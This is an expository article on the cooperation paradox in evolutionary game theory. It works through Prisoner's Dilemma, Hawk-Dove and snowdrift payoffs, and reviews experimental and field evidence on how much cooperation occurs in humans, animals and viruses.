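# The Cooperation Paradox in Evolutionary Game Theory

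## What the two games predict

Evolutionary game theory is the branch of biology that studies behaviour whose success depends on what others do. A stag that fights recklessly may do very well among timid rivals and very badly among other reckless ones, so which way of fighting spreads depends on how the rest of the population fights. Biologists treat such situations as games in which each way of behaving is a strategy, each encounter brings the players a gain or a loss, and players whose strategies gain more leave more descendants.

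Evolutionary game theory has difficulty explaining cooperation. An individual that gives up food, time or safety for another should, on the face of it, leave fewer offspring than one that accepts the help and gives nothing back. Feigel (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation and communication skills as a consequence of environment fluctuations*, called this difficulty the "Cooperation Paradox" and tied it to two standard models, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Hawk-Dove game. Games of this kind favour single selfish winners. Feigel wrote that they match our notion of reality but predict a "lower level of cooperation than it is believed to be present in nature". The predicted level can be worked out algebraically, but the actual level has to be measured, and Feigel leaves it open by writing "believed".

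### Payoffs, stability and change

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built game theory for the social sciences. Its players are people who reason about each other's choices, and a payoff is whatever the player values. Riechert and Hammerstein (1983) explain in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context* how biologists changed both parts. The payoff becomes the change in an individual's expected Darwinian fitness, roughly its expected number of offspring. Natural selection replaces reasoned choice, and each animal or plant follows an inherited programme.

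The British biologist John Maynard Smith thought game theory was easier to apply to animals than to people. An economist has trouble putting money and death on the same numerical scale, but a biologist can, at least in principle, measure both a meal and an injury by their effect on the number of offspring. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) gave this as the main justification for the approach. A payoff is the difference between outcomes, not a total. If two birds contest a territory, the value of winning is the number of offspring the winner can expect to raise there minus the number the loser can expect to raise in the poorer habitat it has to settle for, so winning is worth little if that habitat is nearly as good.

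Maynard Smith also needed something to put in place of a rational solution. In an interview for Web of Stories he remarked that there is no need to think an animal clever, since it is "probably as thick as two planks". One looks instead for an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to a player of strategy I against a player of strategy J. Under the conditions in Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

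- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, practically every opponent is an I, so what matters is how well I and J each do against I. The second line deals with ties. If J does exactly as well against I as I does, J can become more common by chance until J players start to meet each other. To remain stable, I must then do better against J than J does. A biologist can show a strategy to be stable only against the alternatives considered. A stable population may also be a mixture, either because each animal varies its behaviour at random in the right proportions or because different animals have different fixed habits.

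An ESS is a resting point. To follow a population on its way there, biologists use the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978:

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i − F̄)

Here x_i is the share of the population that uses strategy i, F_i is the average payoff of that strategy, and F̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) point out in *Evolutionary game theory* that every stable rest point of this equation is also a Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning a state in which no player gains by switching alone. Stable outcomes in the biological theory are therefore equilibria in the economic theory, even though the biological theory doesn't assume that players reason.

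### Cooperation and altruism

Not all biologists use these two words the same way, and West, Griffin and Gardner warned in *Social semantics* that loose terms can produce needless disputes. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, define cooperation as a trait that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung benefits the beetles that feed and breed in it, but it is not cooperation under this definition because elephants would produce it even if there were no beetles.

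Altruism is narrower than cooperation. W. D. Hamilton, the biologist who worked out the theory of kin selection, classified social behaviour by its effect on the actor and the recipient. It is mutual benefit if both gain, selfishness if the actor gains at the recipient's expense, altruism if the actor loses and the recipient gains, and spite if both lose. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a study of cooperation in the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, specifies that these effects are measured over a lifetime. A bird that gives up a meal today and gets two back next month has therefore cooperated without being altruistic.

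When individuals group at random, natural selection can favour cooperation that gives the cooperator a direct net benefit, but not altruistic cooperation. *The evolution of adhesiveness as a social adaptation* gives this as a standard result. Yeast cells that secrete invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, are an example of cooperators that benefit directly. Most of the glucose they release goes to their neighbours, but while producers are rare, the little they keep is enough to give them an advantage.

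### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this type at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker contributed the name and the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for informing on the other. Whatever the other does, each suspect is better off confessing. But if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

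For evolutionary purposes the story boils down to two numbers. A cooperator pays a cost c so that its partner receives a benefit b. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, writes the payoffs in this form, and with b = 3 and c = 1 they are:

| Payoff to the row player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
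| Cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Defection yields exactly c more whatever the partner does, so it dominates. Yet two cooperators get 2 each, while two defectors get 0. Taking turns exploiting each other would not beat mutual cooperation, because alternating between 3 and −1 averages 1.

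In the general definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs rank from highest to lowest as the temptation to defect on a cooperator, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the payoff of the lone cooperator, or "sucker". The payoffs here fit this order, since 3 > 2 > 0 > −1. Defection is also an ESS, because a lone cooperator among defectors gets −1 while they get 0. Cooperation is not an ESS, because a lone defector among cooperators gets 3 while they get 2.

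Now let a share x of a large population cooperate, and let everybody meet at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, so it averages 2x − (1 − x), which is 3x − 1. A defector averages 3x. Both kinds receive the same amount of help, 3x, since chance alone decides whom they meet, and only the cooperators pay for it. The average over the whole population is 2x. With these values the replicator equation becomes

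dx/dt = x[(3x − 1) − 2x] = −x(1 − x),

and for any b and c it is dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever the population contains both kinds, so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point. The odds of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x), shrink in proportion to e^(−ct). To go from 99% cooperators to 1%, the odds must fall from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so with c = 1 the decline takes about 9.2 time units. It starts slowly, taking 2.4 units to go from 99% to 90%, and then only another 4.4 to reach 10%. The time is inversely proportional to the cost, so if the cost were a tenth as large, the same decline would take 92 units.

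The benefit b has dropped out of the equation. Cooperators die out at the same speed whether their help is worth 3 or 3,000 to the recipient, because under random meeting the help reaches defectors just as often. As cooperators die out, the average payoff, 2x, drops from 1.98 to 0.02, contrary to the common picture of natural selection as a process that improves populations. Ronald Fisher's proof that mean fitness never falls does not apply here, because an individual's fitness depends on what the others are like. If the population starts with any defectors, it ends up with only defectors, a conclusion Roca and colleagues call "immediate and disappointing".

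A cooperator in this game is an altruist in Hamilton's sense, because it loses c whatever its partner does and has no later encounter in which to get anything back.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The Hawk-Dove game came out of a different puzzle, which was why animals show restraint in fights. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, began with male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer that crash antlers furiously but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. Arabian oryx have horns that point so far backwards that two males must kneel to fight. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought that selection between groups works only in special circumstances, and looked for an advantage to the individual.

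Maynard Smith and Price used a computer to simulate 2,000 contests for each possible pairing of five strategies. Contestants gained 60 points for a win, lost 100 for a serious injury, and gained up to 20 for a quick finish. Hawk, which always fights dangerously, averaged −19.5 against another Hawk. Mouse, which runs at the first sign of danger, averaged 19.5 against a Hawk, so a population of Hawks could not last. They concluded that the stable strategy was Retaliator, which displays peacefully but hits back when attacked.

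Retaliator does not strictly meet the definition of an ESS, because it ties with Mouse on both lines. The two never provoke each other, so all four of their pairings earn 29.0 in the table of results, and nothing prevents Mouse from drifting into the population. Maynard Smith and Price noticed the tie and worked out that once Mouse exceeds 7%, a more provocative version of Retaliator takes over. The result also depends on how dangerous the weapons are. If a single dangerous move caused serious injury nine times in ten instead of one in ten, Hawk would be stable, since the animal that struck first would nearly always win.

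Textbooks usually credit the 1973 article with the simpler two-strategy game, which Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, call "strictly speaking not correct". Maynard Smith remembered inventing it in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when talk of hawks and doves was popular, and the 1976 article with Parker sets out its payoff table. Two animals contest a resource of value V. A hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats, while a dove displays and retreats if attacked. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or of suffering an injury that costs C. Two doves settle the matter without injury, again with even chances. With V = 2 and C = 6:

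| Payoff to the row player | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −2 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

The better strategy is the opposite of the opponent's. Against a dove, a hawk gets 2 and a dove gets 1, while against a hawk, a dove gets 0 and a hawk gets −2. The snowdrift game, another common model of cooperation, has the same ordering of payoffs. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 4p and a dove 1 − p. The two averages are equal at p = 1/3, or V/C in general. The replicator equation gives dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 3p), so hawks increase when they make up less than a third of the population and decrease when they make up more.

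The mixture is an ESS because it meets the tie-breaking condition. In a population that is one third hawk, a pure hawk or a pure dove earns the same as everyone else. But an animal that escalates one time in three does better against each pure type than that type does against itself. It averages −2/3 against a pure hawk, where another pure hawk gets −2, and 4/3 against a pure dove, where another pure dove gets 1, so neither pure strategy can spread.

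At this equilibrium, two doves meet peacefully in four ninths of all encounters, a dove gives way to a hawk in another four ninths, and two hawks fight in the remaining ninth. The average payoff is 2/3, compared with 1 in a population of only doves. Injuries account for the difference of 1/3, because one encounter in nine leads to an injury that reduces the payoff by 6, or an average of 3 for each of the two animals. The first hawk to appear in a population of doves would receive 2, twice what the doves receive.

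The Prisoner's Dilemma predicts no cooperation, while the Hawk-Dove game predicts some restraint. But a dove that retreats saves itself an expected loss of 2, and the hawk's gain is a side effect, like the beetle's gain from the elephant. The retreat is not altruism, and it is doubtful whether it counts as cooperation under West and Griffin's definition.

Restraint also depends on an injury doing more harm than the prize does good. If the prize is worth V = 2 and an injury subtracts C = 1, the payoffs are 1/2 each for two hawks, 2 for a hawk against a dove, 0 for the dove, and 1 each for two doves. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so everyone escalates. Consistent with this, Leimar and McNamara report that dangerous fights occur where the loser has little future reproduction to protect. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, since at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig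 wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in a fig.

### The assumptions behind the results

Roca and colleagues list four conditions for the replicator equation: an infinitely large population, random meeting, no mutation, and growth in proportion to the payoff difference. Mutation is easy to add, and they do not consider its absence a severe problem. Random meeting is a much bigger assumption. The two games, as worked out here, add several more assumptions, and each proposed explanation of cooperation drops one.

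| Assumption | What it does in the calculation | Explanations that drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals meet at random | Help reaches cooperators and defectors equally often | Kinship, local interaction, competition between groups |
| Partners meet once | Nobody can return a favour or withhold one | Repeated encounters |
| Nobody recognises a partner's record or intentions | A player cannot reserve its help for cooperators | Reputation, limits on deception |
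| Nobody can impose a penalty | Defecting always saves the full cost c | Punishment |
| The payoffs are these, and stay fixed | Selection pushes the same way for ever | A different game, payoffs that change |

Some of these assignments are rough. Competition between groups, for example, involves a second level of selection as well as non-random meeting. Payoffs can also vary in more than one way. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, fighting ability evolves along with behaviour, which changes the odds and costs of a fight.

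Feigel sorted the explanations differently, into three groups. In the first, helping serves the helper's interests in a way that is not obvious, by benefiting relatives or the group, earning a later reward or avoiding punishment. In the second, populations have not yet reached their optimum, or fluctuate widely around it. On this account, every assumption in the table holds but the process has not finished. This is more plausible when the cost of helping, c, is small, because cooperation then takes longer to collapse. The third group consists of physical constraints, such as an inability to deceive. Feigel thought these were probably the only route to cooperation between unrelated individuals with no common past or future, and built a model that combines such constraints with payoffs that vary over time.

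Maynard Smith and Parker modified the Hawk-Dove game by letting the contestants recognise which of them had found the resource first. If every animal follows the rule "escalate if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder" and is the owner half the time, then with V = 2 and C = 6 each gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 1. A pure hawk in this population gets 2 as owner but −2 as intruder, because every owner fights back, so it averages 0. A pure dove averages 1/2. The convention is therefore stable. No animal is injured, and the average payoff rises from 2/3 at the mixed equilibrium of the basic game to 1, the same as in a population of doves. The opposite convention, in which owners retreat, is equally stable.

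It is less clear whether animals follow this convention. Male speckled wood butterflies hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In a field experiment, a researcher netted the owner of a patch and released it after another male had moved in. The newcomer won every time, as the convention requires. But in later field observations, owners that had left for a while typically won their patches back. Leimar and McNamara think that owners usually win because they fight better or have more to lose, rather than by convention.

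## How much cooperation is observed

The belief Feigel mentions is easiest to test in people, because an experimenter sets the payoffs and can have partners meet only once. If players care only about money, they should all defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

### One-shot games between people

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of published Prisoner's Dilemma experiments and found that players cooperated 47.4% of the time on average across 37 studies. Rates ranged from 5% to 96.9%, so the average is a poor guide to any single experiment. Sally concluded that pure self-interest usually fails to account for the results, and that it even predicts the wrong direction for the effect of monetary stakes.

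Some of the spread comes from how the experiments were designed. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* combined 511 American studies of Prisoner's Dilemmas and similar group games, run between 1956 and 2017 with 63,342 participants. When players could talk to each other, their odds of cooperating were about 70% higher. Playing for real money instead of hypothetical sums made no detectable difference, and students cooperated about as much as other adults. Cooperation among strangers rose slightly over the six decades.

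Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, report cooperation rates in an anonymous game played once for a small sum. They recruited people online in Japan in the summer of 2021 and compared them with an earlier American sample. Everyone first had to pass a test on the game's payoffs. With a human partner, 41% cooperated in Japan and 49% in the United States, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of about a hundred. Karpus and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,506 studies that found little variation in cooperation across 70 societies.

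Among players who predicted that their human partner would cooperate, 73% cooperated in Japan and 71% in the United States. The overall rates imply that only 10 to 20% of those who predicted defection cooperated. The prediction should not matter to somebody who cares only about money, since defecting pays more in either case.

### Which payoffs matter

Economists label the four payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker). In the game with b = 3 and c = 1 they are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants to find out which differences between these payoffs matter. Mengel's indices are

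- RISK = (P − S)/P, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating alone
- TEMPT = (T − R)/T, the share of the top payoff that a player gives up by not exploiting a cooperator
- EFF = (R − P)/R, the share of the mutual-cooperation payoff that both players lose if both defect.

RISK best explained why cooperation varied across one-shot games, and TEMPT best explained the variation in games with a fixed number of rounds.

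Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, dispute the finding about one-shot games. In some games in Mengel's collection, the payoffs were not in the order a prisoner's dilemma requires, or players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. After dropping those games and controlling for EFF, Gächter and colleagues found no significant effect of RISK or TEMPT.

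They then ran three experiments with 1,993 participants. The most careful design used eight games to vary each index while holding the other two constant. RISK had no detectable effect on cooperation in any experiment. TEMPT reduced cooperation, but only when the same people played several games and could compare them. Only EFF had an effect in all three experiments. More people cooperated when they gained more from mutual cooperation.

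This result is awkward for the evolutionary model, because the benefit b dropped out of the replicator equation and so its size should not affect the decline of cooperators. Yet if b rises from 3 to 5 while c stays at 1, the gain from mutual cooperation doubles from 2 to 4, and people should cooperate more often. The effect may not extend to groups, because *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found no such response in one-time group games.

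People also react to payoff changes that make no difference in the model. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged, because only differences from the average payoff matter. Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025), in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, did this to turn some outcomes into losses. Participants cooperated more when cooperating could help them avoid a loss, and defected more when defecting could, even at their partner's expense. The one-shot choices were hypothetical, which weakens that evidence, but the repeated games involved real money and gave the same result.

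### Why contributions fall

In a public goods game, a whole group faces the dilemma. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 units of money and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every unit contributed returns 0.4 to each member, including the contributor. A player therefore loses 0.6 on each unit contributed, whatever the others do. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32, compared with 20 if nobody gives. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends up with 44, and a lone contributor who gives everything ends up with 8.

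*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) covers 237 games of this type with 17,940 participants. Players contributed an average of 49% of their money in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. At that rate, they would be about 27% in the tenth round. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) note in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that cooperation in these experiments declines but rarely disappears.

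There are two main explanations for the decline. One is that most people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute if others do. They start out optimistic, discover that some group members give less, and cut back to avoid being exploited. The other is that most people want money for themselves but don't realize at first that contributing leaves them with less, and they give less as they learn this.

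The size of the cooperation paradox in humans depends on which of these explanations is right. Conditional cooperators knowingly pay a cost for the sake of others or of fairness, and evolutionary theory needs to explain why. If most contributors are confused, much of the 49% is a mistake. Because the selfish choice in this game is to give nothing, any error looks like generosity, a problem that *A deflationary approach to economic games* raises.

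### The case for confusion

A player can't have much concern for a computer's welfare, so Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play with computers. They found the same types of player as in games between people, including conditional cooperators, who match what the rest of the group gives. About half the players in such experiments are classified as conditional cooperators, according to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, even though nobody benefits from their contributions. People who misunderstood how to maximise their income also tended to cooperate more.

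*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) tested the two explanations more directly with 616 participants in Lausanne. Everyone first played one round with computers that chose at random, and 82% contributed something, giving 41% of their money on average. They then played nine rounds with three other people. After each round, some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only what the others had contributed, some saw both, and some saw neither.

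Giving fell from 47% to 29% in groups that saw only the others' contributions. This was not significantly faster than in groups that saw nothing, even though disappointed conditional cooperators should cut back when they see how little others give. In groups that saw their own earnings, giving fell from 49% to 18%. Adding earnings to the information about contributions also sped up the decline, although a player who understood the rules could have worked out the earnings from the contributions. Afterwards, only 25% of players knew that the contribution that would earn them the most does not depend on what others give. 54% said they had tried to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 28% said they had tried to avoid unequal outcomes.

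Burton-Chellew and West had another way to separate the explanations. It is harder to learn from your own earnings when other people's contributions swing them up and down. Burton-Chellew and West measured how much of the possible range of earnings a player controls by

i = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)],

where N is the size of the group and m is the return to each member per unit contributed. The numerator is the most a player can lose by contributing, and m(N − 1) is the most that the rest of the group can add. In the four-player game above, with m = 0.4, i is 0.6/1.8, or one third. Confused players should learn faster when i is larger, and across the 237 games contributions did fall faster there.

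They also had 216 people put virtual coins into a "black box" without telling them that their coins affected other players. In groups of three with m = 0.4, where i is 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In groups of twelve, or with m = 0.8, i was 11 or 12% and contributions ended just above 50%. The decline can't have come from disappointment with other players, since the participants did not know there were any.

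The most telling evidence may come from games in which m is greater than 1, so that contributing everything is best for the player as well as the group. Players who understood such a game would give everything whether they were selfish or altruistic. In the ten games of this kind that Burton-Chellew and West analysed, players began by giving about 66% of what they had. Altruism can't explain this shortfall, though misunderstanding or spite could.

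### Replies to the confusion objection

Some experiments do not support confusion as the explanation for contributions. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, compared the standard game with one in which players had only limited information, and found that simple learning could not reproduce the way contributions usually change. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. Those participants did not contribute significantly less than the others.

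In 2024 Guangrong Wang and colleagues required participants to answer ten questions about the game correctly before playing. By their measure, only 2.5% to 4% then misunderstood it, and they concluded that confusion could not explain cooperation. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, objected that 74% of participants in one of the two experiments still got the earlier comprehension question, about whether the best contribution depends on what others give, wrong. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, pointed out that the study had no comparison group with the usual, briefer instructions, and that people still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, maintained that experimenters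 should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

Part of this disagreement is over what counts as confusion. Someone may know that giving nothing earns the most and still give to a computer out of habit, or because contributing feels right. Researchers would classify that person as confused if they used a test with computers, but not if they used a quiz. Under either definition, a habit of matching what others give may have benefited people outside the laboratory, and it would then still need an evolutionary explanation.

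In the study by Karpus and colleagues, 49% of American participants cooperated when their partner was a person and 36% when it was an artificial agent. Both groups had the same payoffs and passed the same test, so the gap is more likely to come from some people caring who their partner is than from a misreading of the payoffs. But this doesn't explain why 36% cooperated with an artificial agent. Similarly, participants in Lausanne gave 41% to random computers and between 47% and 49% in the first round with people. It seems safe to say that the usual rate of nearly one half overstates how much people will knowingly give up to help a stranger, and that the true rate is above zero, though how far above is unsettled.

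### Cooperation outside the laboratory

In *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives*, Lange and Waring (2025) studied food-buying clubs, where payoffs are easier to identify than in most real groups. The clubs order in bulk from wholesalers. If a case of flour holds 50 pounds and the members want only 40 between them, the order fails unless somebody takes more than they wanted. Lange and Waring used the purchase records of 35 clubs with 1,528 members, covering 10,261 shared purchases.

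The records contain what people bought but not what they wanted, so Lange and Waring had to infer who helped whom. They assumed that the member who took the smaller share of an item was helping the one who took the larger share, and on this measure members returned 88% of the help they received. On a stricter measure, which counted only cases in which a member bought an item once alongside somebody who bought it repeatedly, the figure was 46%. For 13 clubs they also knew the order in which members signed up for each item, and when they treated members who signed up later as the helpers, the figure was 63%.

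The 88% figure probably overstates cooperation. If two members with different tastes share many items, each will sometimes take the smaller share without doing the other a favour. Lange and Waring accept this and treat 88% as an upper bound that includes plain coordination. Members of such clubs may also be unusually cooperative people. In an earlier study, club members gave 71% of their money in a public goods game, more than other published groups. The figures measure how often members return help, so they can't be compared with the 47.4% of cooperative choices in Sally's review.

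The clubs show how hard it is to classify a single act. A member who buys ten pounds of unwanted flour may expect a favour next month. The purchase turns out to be cooperation that benefited the member if the favour comes, and a gift if it never does. Lange and Waring note that members may not know how to regard a contribution until long afterwards.

### Helping and restraint in other species

Biologists often describe cooperation as common in nature. *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation* cites evidence of "a high level of cooperation" in bacteria, animals and humans, and calls it an apparent paradox. No single percentage sums up this evidence, because cooperation takes very different forms.

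In some birds, such as the Florida scrub jay, young adults stay on their parents' territory and bring food to the next brood instead of nesting themselves. Observers can measure this help by counting feeding trips. In a honeybee colony, one queen lays nearly all the eggs while tens of thousands of workers build, forage and defend the nest. In some ants, the workers have no ovaries. Because these colonies have only one or a few queens, most of their members do not reproduce.

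Microbes cooperate by releasing useful substances. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* secretes molecules that bind iron, and neighbouring cells can take up the iron whether or not they make the molecules. Biologists can measure how much each cell secretes and grow producers and non-producers together. Animals also show restraint in fights. Red deer stags roar at each other and walk side by side, and many challengers withdraw before locking antlers. A withdrawing stag protects itself, like the dove in the Hawk-Dove game, so the number of peaceful contests does not measure altruism.

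### Why counting helpful acts is not enough

Suppose a young bird helps at a nest and its parents raise three more chicks as a result, so b = 3. If the helper could have raised one chick of its own, the cost is c = 1 and the help is altruistic, provided the helper gets nothing back later. If it could not have bred because all the territories were taken, the cost may be close to zero. If helping gives it a good chance of inheriting the territory, it may gain more offspring over its life than it gives up, which makes c negative. An observer would count the same number of feeding trips in all three cases, but only the first fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. To tell them apart, a biologist has to know how many offspring similar birds have over their lives if they don't help, which field studies seldom measure.

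The Hawk-Dove game is even harder to contradict by counting fights. At equilibrium two hawks meet in (V/C)² of all contests, which was one in nine with V = 2 and C = 6 and would be one in a hundred with C = 20. A biologist who sees a fight in one contest out of a hundred can always suppose that C is ten times V. Counting fights tests the model only if someone measures V and C independently.

In laboratory games, the experimenter knows the costs and benefits exactly, but only in money. Cooperative choices in these games show that people don't always maximise their earnings in an experiment, which is a problem for an economic model of selfish players. They don't show that cooperators leave fewer descendants, because losing the equivalent of a dollar or two has no noticeable effect on how many children a person has. Laboratory cooperation is a problem for evolutionary theory only if we assume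 that the same tendencies lead people to have fewer children in ordinary life, or did so in the past.

### Three separate puzzles

"Observed cooperation" lumps together at least three things that need explaining, and a good explanation of one may be useless for the others.

Sterile workers are the clearest case of altruism. They never have offspring of their own, whatever favours they later receive, so the cost of helping is hardly in doubt, whereas for nest helpers it can be. But the workers in a colony are usually close relatives, so the assumption that individuals meet at random is plainly false for them.

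The situation is nearly reversed for help among non-relatives. Superb starlings and vampire bats sometimes help unrelated individuals, but the same animals meet repeatedly, and giving up a meal or making a feeding trip is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a lifetime of reproduction. The difficulty is finding out whether the helper loses anything in the long run, and what stops its partners from taking help without returning it.

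Human help to strangers is different because, in the laboratory, the helper gains nothing through kinship or future meetings. The behaviour is easy to produce, and its cost is certain but tiny. Cooperation in these games also depends on players' expectations and tends to fade with repetition unless players can, for example, punish free riders. Some of it may be mistakes. The questions here are why people have the motives and habits that lead them to cooperate in such games, and whether these ever reduced fitness in the situations in which they evolved.

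## Whether the Prisoner's Dilemma is the game being played

Cooperators died out in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its payoffs give a helper the whole cost c and none of the benefit b. Help in nature may not work like that. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that most theory and laboratory work on human cooperation has assumed payoffs of this kind, and calls the assumption flawed. With other payoffs, cooperation can be stable even among unrelated partners who meet at random and only once.

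### Four games from one table

Two comparisons decide what happens in a two-player game: T against R if the partner cooperates, and P against S if the partner defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, defecting wins both comparisons by 1. Changing T, S or both produces three other games:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Result under random meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Everyone defects |
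| Snowdrift | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| By-product mutualism | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Everyone cooperates |

In by-product mutualism, an individual does best by cooperating no matter what its partner does, and the partner's gain is a side effect. A gazelle that joins a herd to lower its own risk of being caught also lowers the risk for the others. This behavior needs no special explanation, and it may not even count as cooperation under West and Griffin's definition, since the gazelle would join even if the herd gained nothing.

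Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, showed that if payoffs add up, pairs can only play a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game in which everyone cooperates. If a helper bears a cost c and gets back an amount a from its own act, helping changes its payoff by a − c whatever the partner does. Helping is therefore the better choice against every partner when a is greater than c, and the worse choice against every partner when a is less than c. A snowdrift game requires two acts of help to be worth less together than the sum of their separate effects, and a stag hunt requires them to be worth more.

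### Splitting the cost

In the snowdrift story, a drift blocks the road between two drivers. Each would rather stay in the car while the other shovels, but would also rather shovel alone than not get home. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, give both drivers the benefit b if anyone clears the road, and let two shovellers split the cost c. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are:

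| Payoff to the row player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c/2 = 2.5 | b − c = 2 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 2 + 0.5x and a defector averages 3x. The two are equal when x = (b − c)/(b − c/2) = 2/2.5 = 0.8. Below 80%, cooperators earn more than defectors and their share grows, and above 80% they earn less and it shrinks. The payoffs have the same order as in the Hawk-Dove game, and the mixture is stable for the same reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same b and c, the stable share of cooperators was zero.

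When 80% of drivers cooperate, the average payoff is 2.4, compared with 2.5 if everyone cooperated. A cooperator and a defector together get the same total as two cooperators (2 + 3 = 2.5 + 2.5), so the loss comes entirely from the 4% of pairs in which both drivers stay in the car. Each of those drivers gets 0 instead of 2.5, which lowers the population average by 0.1. Full cooperation is unstable because a lone defector among cooperators gets 3.

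The loss grows as c rises. With c = 2, half the population cooperates and the average payoff is 1.5, compared with 2 under full cooperation. If c rises above b, a player who shovels alone does worse than if nobody shovels, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. With c = 4, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.

### Measured payoffs in a virus

Phi6 is a virus that infects bacteria. When several of these viruses enter one cell, they share the proteins the cell makes from their genes, so a virus can gain by contributing little and taking a large share. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) describes how Paul Turner and Lin Chao kept three populations for 250 generations at five viruses per cell, and three more at one virus per 500 cells. The viruses from the crowded populations did well when they shared cells, but poorly when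 they infected cells alone.

In 1999 Turner and Chao worked out the payoffs for one of these evolved viruses. They mixed it with its ancestor in five different proportions and measured how well each reproduced in shared cells. Extrapolating from these measurements, they estimated that the evolved virus had 1.99 times the ancestor's fitness when it was very rare and 1.28 times when it was nearly universal. When the two types infected separate cells, the evolved virus had only 0.83 of the ancestor's fitness. An ancestor surrounded by evolved viruses must therefore have a fitness of 0.83/1.28, or 0.65.

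With the fitness of ancestors among themselves set at 1, the payoffs are T = 1.99, R = 1, P = 0.83 and S = 0.65, the order that defines a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defectors replace cooperators, and the population ends up 17% less fit. Some of these values are approximate because they come from extending a fitted line. But S is lower than P as long as the evolved virus, even when common, outcompetes the ancestor, and it did so at every proportion tested. Singhal and colleagues write that the evolved virus may cheat by packing its own genome into the shared protein shells more often than its rivals do, but nobody has confirmed this.

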